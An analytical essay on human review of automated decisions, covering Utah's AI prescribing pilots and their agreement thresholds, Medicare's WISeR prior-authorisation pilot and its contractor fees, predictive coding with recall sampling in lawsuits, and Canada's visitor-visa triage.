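In October 2026, Utah announced pilots with three more companies. One of them, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's first list has about 148 drugs and that the company will start with the lower-risk ones. The state says this pilot has clearer liability terms and better access to medical records than Doctronic's, which critics had faulted on both points.

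The other two companies go beyond renewals. Expect Fitness treats pelvic-floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), its AI assigns diagnosis codes based on a patient's questionnaire answers, then drafts a home exercise plan. Licensed physical therapists review the plans at first.

Nolla Health's AI will diagnose acne and write first prescriptions for it. The app grades the acne from photographs of the face from five angles and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot is only for adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. The AI can't prescribe oral drugs. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KPCW's *Utah's new agreements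 could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that acne is very common and comparatively low-risk.

Two physicians will review every Nolla prescription in the first stage, which will include 100 patients, according to Cybernews. In the second stage, with 400 patients, the AI will send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and physicians will review them all afterwards. In the final stage, they will review at least 10% of prescriptions. Holland & Knight reports that to advance, the AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time. It must also catch every "hard stop", a fact such as pregnancy that rules out the drug and requires a physician.

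A numerical threshold improves on Doctronic's original contract, but 100 patients are too few to measure agreement precisely. If the AI matches the physicians on 95 of 100 prescriptions, its true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. An AI with a true rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of reaching the threshold by luck, and one with a rate of 97% would have an 8% chance of missing it.

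With two physicians on each case, the result also depends on what counts as agreement. Doctronic's five-month figures would fail a 95% threshold if only the first physician's view counted (91%) and pass it if either physician's approval was enough (97%). The state should set the counting rule before the reviews start, so that nobody can choose it after seeing the results.

The requirement to miss no hard stops is a better test of safety, because a single dangerous approval is enough to hold the AI back. But it tests the AI only on patients who have a hard-stop condition. If ten of the first 100 patients do and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of such patients in the long run. Nolla could test this much more thoroughly with invented patients, including some who mention a pregnancy only in passing.

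Utah started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's results in the spring of 2026, and in October it announced a network of evaluators who will also examine new proposals before approval. Evaluators will learn little about safety if they only recount how often Doctronic's physicians agreed with the AI. They would learn more if outside physicians did blinded reviews of a random sample of approved renewals, using each patient's full medical record.

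Nolla's pilot could also measure whether patients' acne improves. Acne usually responds to treatment within a few months, and the app already photographs patients' faces. Dermatologists could compare photographs from before and after treatment, without knowing whether an AI or a physician had chosen the cream, and finish before the 12-month pilot ends. For Doctronic's blood-pressure renewals, the outcome that matters may be a stroke many years later, so the state will have to rely for much longer on blood-pressure readings, hospital admissions and physicians' opinions.

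## Insurance claims, legal documents and visa applications

Doctronic gains from a high agreement rate, but other organisations that automate review have different incentives. Medicare's contractors earn money by refusing treatment, a company facing a lawsuit may prefer not to find certain emails, and an immigration department wants to shorten its queue.

### Medicare's prior authorisation pilot

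Under prior authorisation, a doctor asks an insurer to agree to pay for a treatment before providing it. This is rare in traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. In Medicare Advantage, the version that private insurers run, almost everyone needs prior authorisation for some services.

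In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing prior authorisation in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It hired one technology company for each state. The pilot, called WISeR, is due to run until the end of 2031 and covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS postponed two other services, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

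CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or waste, and it has good reason to worry about some of them. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an analysis by KFF, a health research organisation, which found that traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on these services in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of that, and their average cost per service had risen about ninefold in five years. A false approval can also injure the patient, who may have an operation they didn't need.

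Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a doctor who wants approval uploads the patient's records, and a company checks them against Medicare's written coverage rules. The company's software can approve a request alone, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. California's SB 1120 also allows only clinicians to decide against the patient.

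The head of Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval get an immediate yes (*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, 2026). The figure excludes requests that the data don't support, so it isn't the software's approval rate for all requests. Little else is public about how the companies' software works, including whether it learned from past reviewers' decisions or applies the coverage rules directly.

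After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. But a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and been refused payment, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Before treating the patient, the doctor has to warn them that Medicare probably won't pay, so a patient who can't risk having to pay the bill can't get as far as an appeal.

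Doctors may also skip prior authorisation. A clinician working for the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so the doctor or patient takes the same financial risk.

### How the contractors are paid

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a contractor can earn a fee when it refuses a request that doesn't meet the coverage rules. The fee is a share of what Medicare spends on average for that service in the region. The contractor gets nothing for an approval or for a refusal that is later overturned. It can earn only one fee per patient for each service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it pays for reviewing every resubmission. CMS argues that this encourages accurate decisions the first time.

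Whether wrong refusals are profitable for the contractor depends on how often patients and their doctors give up. Suppose the contractor earns a $100 fee for each refusal that stands, each clinician review costs it $20, and any doctor who resubmits a wrongly refused request wins. If 40% give up, the contractor earns an average of $40 in fees per wrong refusal. It spends $20 on the first review and an average of $12 on resubmissions, which leaves a profit of $8. If only 10% give up, it loses $28. At these invented prices, wrong refusals are profitable whenever more than a third give up.

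CMS also audits decisions and lowers the fees of contractors that are slow or inaccurate. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of the pilot's records, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued to get. According to EFF, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A contractor that lost 10% of each fee could make up the money by issuing 11% more refusals that it is paid for. But CMS can also withhold payment entirely or end the contract, which is a much stronger deterrent if contractors expect CMS to do so.

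### Refusals and delays

EFF found that two of the six contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. Federal and company officials estimated that doctors in Texas got approval at the first attempt for about 62% of requests, according to the *Washington Post*, as cited in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The Texas contractor says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care.

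Ohio had the opposite problem at first. About a month before the launch, its contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request in the meantime. High refusal rates in one state and automatic approval in another can't both reflect how much unnecessary treatment doctors were requesting.

Contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS sent warnings or demands for information to four of the six contractors in the first three months. Some contractors blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

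The University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers to prior authorization requests in April, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the Medicare pilot, but her figures come from the hospitals.

Overall appeal rates would help show how many refusals were wrong. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for these rates and for the share of requests refused in each state. Even complete figures would leave out the patients who gave up, and the fee gives contractors the most reason to be careless about those patients.

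The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect is an October 2026 *JAMA* study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in the six states with changes in the rest of the country over the same months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the other covered services fell by 19.5%. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in services that CMS had planned to include but postponed. The approval requirement therefore probably caused the decline.

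Back injections were down about 21% in the first three months and about 9% in the next three. Some of the early drop may therefore have been treatment that was only delayed until doctors had learned the system or the contractors had cleared their backlogs.

Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, interprets the result favourably because experts consider these services to be of little value to many patients. But treatment would have fallen just as much if contractors had refused the patients who needed it most. Neprash says that the study can't show whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. CMS has better evidence from an older programme that required prior authorisation for repeated ambulance journeys. An evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. Those outcomes would reveal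 little about the harm of refusing back injections, though, because a patient can be in severe pain for months without going to hospital.

### Whether a person decided

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, needed an injection for back pain so severe that he couldn't drive. His request was refused on 4 March and approved on 30 March, more than seven weeks after his doctor first applied. According to Cantwell's office, he could walk again after the injection. Keith Magnuson, 83, was refused the same kind of treatment three times. In *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026), he said he was outraged to learn after the third refusal that an AI had made the decision.

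CMS says AI never makes the final decision not to pay. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre responsible, told KFF Health News that the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. Asked about errors that doctors suspected came from AI, he said the agency appreciated feedback and would use it to help doctors understand the process. That doesn't address the doctors' complaint that the reviewers misread the files.

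James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, said he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal gave numbness as the reason. An Arizona doctor asked for an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. The head of Humata said he hadn't heard of any cases in which the AI had invented facts. A tired clinician could also have made these mistakes, so they don't prove that software wrote the refusals. But if a clinician did review these files, they missed errors that anyone comparing the refusal with the request should have noticed.

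Magnuson and CMS could both be partly right if a clinician formally made the decision but only glanced at the file before accepting the software's recommendation. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that the required review can overcome automation bias when clinicians have heavy workloads. The contractors' logs could help settle the dispute by showing how long clinicians spent on each file and how often they overruled the software.

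Congress has also questioned who is making these decisions. In May, its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the notice launching the pilot in effect gave the companies authority over certain payment decisions, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress first. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed temporary funding until 11 December, which left the pilot running.

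### Predictive coding in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side generally has to give the other the documents that are relevant to the dispute. A large company may have to search millions of emails, and for decades it would pay junior lawyers to read them one by one. Predictive coding is software that learns a lawyer's decisions about relevance and applies them to the rest of the collection. It usually works like this:

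1. A lawyer who knows the case reads a sample of documents and marks each one relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software learns which words and other features distinguish the two groups, and scores every remaining document.
3. The lawyer marks more documents, often those with the highest scores or those the software is least sure about, and the software updates its scores.
4. When further rounds turn up few new relevant documents, the lawyers set a cut-off. They read the documents above it and discard the rest.
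5. They check a random sample of the discarded documents.

Lawyers call the software's sensitivity its recall, which is the share of relevant documents that it finds. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. A relevant document that the software discards is a false approval, because it passes without a lawyer reading it. An irrelevant document sent to a lawyer is a false refusal, which mostly wastes the lawyer's time.

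Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared this kind of search with manual review in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011). They used results from a 2009 research competition in which teams searched emails from the energy company Enron for documents on assigned topics. Law students and professional document reviewers made the manual decisions. The table shows the averages over five topics.

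| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Manual review | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The computer-assisted reviewers had to read only 1.9% of the documents on average. Recall improved less consistently than precision, and the manual reviewers found a larger share of the relevant documents on two of the five topics. One of the two computer-assisted teams also relied on rules that its experts had written, so its result, which covers one topic, is weak evidence about software that learns from decisions.

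The reference standard may have favoured the software. A senior lawyer made the final ruling on relevance only when a competing team had challenged a decision, and a team had no reason to challenge a mistake that its software shared. Cormack had also worked on the entry that supplied four of the five computer-assisted results. Even so, the study undermined the assumption that having people read everything is the safest method, because those people missed about 40% of the relevant documents.

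In 2012, Judge Andrew Peck ruled that computer-assisted review was an acceptable way to find relevant documents in appropriate cases. The ruling came in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails to search. Peck cited Grossman and Cormack's study and explained that the law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one.

The employees who were suing objected that nobody had shown the method to be reliable. Peck answered that they could examine the results as the search went on. The defendants had agreed to show them the documents used to train the software, including irrelevant ones unless these were legally privileged, and to check a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents at the end. The defendants also wanted to stop after reading the 40,000 highest-scoring documents. Peck refused to set a limit in advance, because the right place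 to stop depended on how many relevant documents remained below it.

### Checking the discarded documents

Suppose the lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 90,000 others. They read a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and find six that are relevant. That is 0.4% of the sample, and 0.4% of 90,000 is 360, so the software has probably missed about 360 relevant documents. The estimated recall is

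4,000 / (4,000 + 360) = 92%.

At a minute per document, the check takes 25 hours, while reading the whole discarded pile would take 1,500.

Six is a small number, so the estimate is uncertain. The true number of missed documents could plausibly be from about 130 to 780, which puts recall between 84% and 97%. If the two sides had agreed on a minimum recall of 90%, this sample would be too small to show whether the search had met it.

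The 0.4% doesn't show how complete the search was unless we also know how many relevant documents the lawyers found. If they had found only 100 and the check had given the same result, they would have found 100 of 460 relevant documents, a recall of 22%. A party could therefore make a very poor search sound excellent by reporting only that 99.6% of its discarded documents were irrelevant.

The check also depends on the lawyer who reads the sample. If that lawyer finds six relevant documents but overlooks three, the correct estimate is 540 missed documents and a recall of 88%. The other side could reduce this risk by having its own lawyer read the sample. Recall also gives every relevant document equal weight, though one email in which a manager admits to discrimination may matter more than all the other missed documents combined.

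Some lawyers now give a language model written instructions instead of training software on their decisions. Relativity, a large supplier of document-review software, sells a tool for this. The lawyers describe the dispute, the people involved and what counts as relevant, much as they would for a team of junior lawyers. The model rates each document and gives its reasons. The lawyers compare its ratings with their own on a sample, rewrite the instructions where the ratings differ, and then run the model on the full collection.

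This saves the lawyers from marking hundreds or thousands of training documents, and the model's reasons can help them find a badly worded instruction. But they need a fresh sample for the final test, because they have rewritten the instructions to fit the first sample. The check on discarded documents works the same way for a language model as for older software, because it doesn't depend on how the documents were discarded.

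### Canada's triage of visitor visas

Someone who applies to visit Canada must satisfy an officer that they are eligible and admissible. Eligibility mainly means that they are likely to leave when their visa runs out. Admissibility covers matters such as criminal convictions and security risks.

In 2018, Canada's immigration department began using software to sort online applications from China and India by complexity, and in 2022 it extended the system to all online visitor-visa applications from outside Canada. Officers wrote some of the system's rules, and machine learning derived others from officers' past decisions. For the most routine applications, the system approves eligibility automatically, and an officer decides only whether the applicant is admissible. For all other applications, an officer decides both.

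According to the department's published impact assessment, the system never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. The department rates the system's impact as moderate, the second of four levels under the government's directive on automated decisions. The directive allows decisions at that level without direct human involvement, so the department has kept more human review than the directive requires. There is good reason for this because a refusal can depend on personal circumstances, such as a sick parent at home, that a rule based on past cases may not cover.

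The department has said it assesses routine applications 87% faster with the system. People with complicated cases could also benefit if officers spend the time saved on those cases.

Critics worry more about the decisions the system learned from. In *Bots at the Gate* (2018), Petra Molnar and Lex Gill warned that automation could reproduce discrimination in Canada's immigration system, and called for a freeze on new systems until the government had proper standards and oversight. Their report came out before the impact assessment, but the problem they describe remains even if the system can only approve applications.

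Suppose two groups of visa applicants are equally likely to go home on time, but officers have refused 5% of the first group and 20% of the second. Rules learned from those decisions may approve most of the first group automatically and leave most of the second to officers, who still refuse 20% of them. The first group now gets faster answers and less scrutiny, even though the software has refused nobody. Officers may also be more suspicious of an application if they know the software did not approve it.

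Applicants who are refused a visitor visa can't appeal to a tribunal, so they have to apply again or ask the Federal Court for permission to have a judge review the decision. The court considers whether the decision was reasonable and fair, not how accurate the department's software is. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that Chinook, another program the department uses, had made the decision. Chinook displays applications so that officers can work through them quickly, and the department says it contains no AI. The court accepted evidence that an officer had made the decision, and dismissed the case.

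### Who pays for the mistakes

| | Medicare's pilot | Legal documents | Canadian visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears a false approval | Taxpayers, and patients who get treatment they don't need | The other side in the lawsuit | Canada, if a visitor overstays |
| Who bears a false refusal | The patient | The side that pays lawyers to read irrelevant documents | The applicant and their family |
| Whether the truth becomes known | Rarely, if the patient goes untreated | Mostly, if lawyers check enough documents | Only for people who were let in |
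| Who can contest the result | The doctor or patient, but formally only after treatment | The other side, before a judge | The applicant, by reapplying or going to court |

The Medicare pilot and Canada's visa system both require a person to make any refusal, but the rule protects applicants better in Canada. A Canadian visa officer earns no more by refusing an application, while the clinician who reviews a refusal in the Medicare pilot works for a company that gets paid only if the refusal stands. The clinician can still be honest and careful, but the company sets their workload and therefore how much time they have to disagree with its software.

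A company searching its own emails for a lawsuit also has an incentive to miss documents that could help its opponent. But the opponent has lawyers and a strong motive to look for gaps, and a judge can order the company to search again. Patients and visa applicants usually have none of these advantages. They also see only their own case, so a patient whose injection is refused can't tell whether the contractor refused a hundred similar requests for the same bad reason.

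The lawyers' sampling method would work for Medicare too, because the contractors still have the records of everyone they refused. CMS could send 1,500 of the 20,000 early refusals to clinicians who don't work for the contractors and haven't seen their decisions. If those clinicians would have approved 60, about 800 of the 20,000 refusals were probably wrong, including some for patients who never complained. CMS already audits its contractors, so it could publish this error rate for each state.

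Sampling would reveal less about visas. A second officer could read refused applications without seeing the first decision, which would show how much the decision depends on the officer but not which applicants would have gone home on time. Canada could learn that only by admitting some people its officers would normally refuse.
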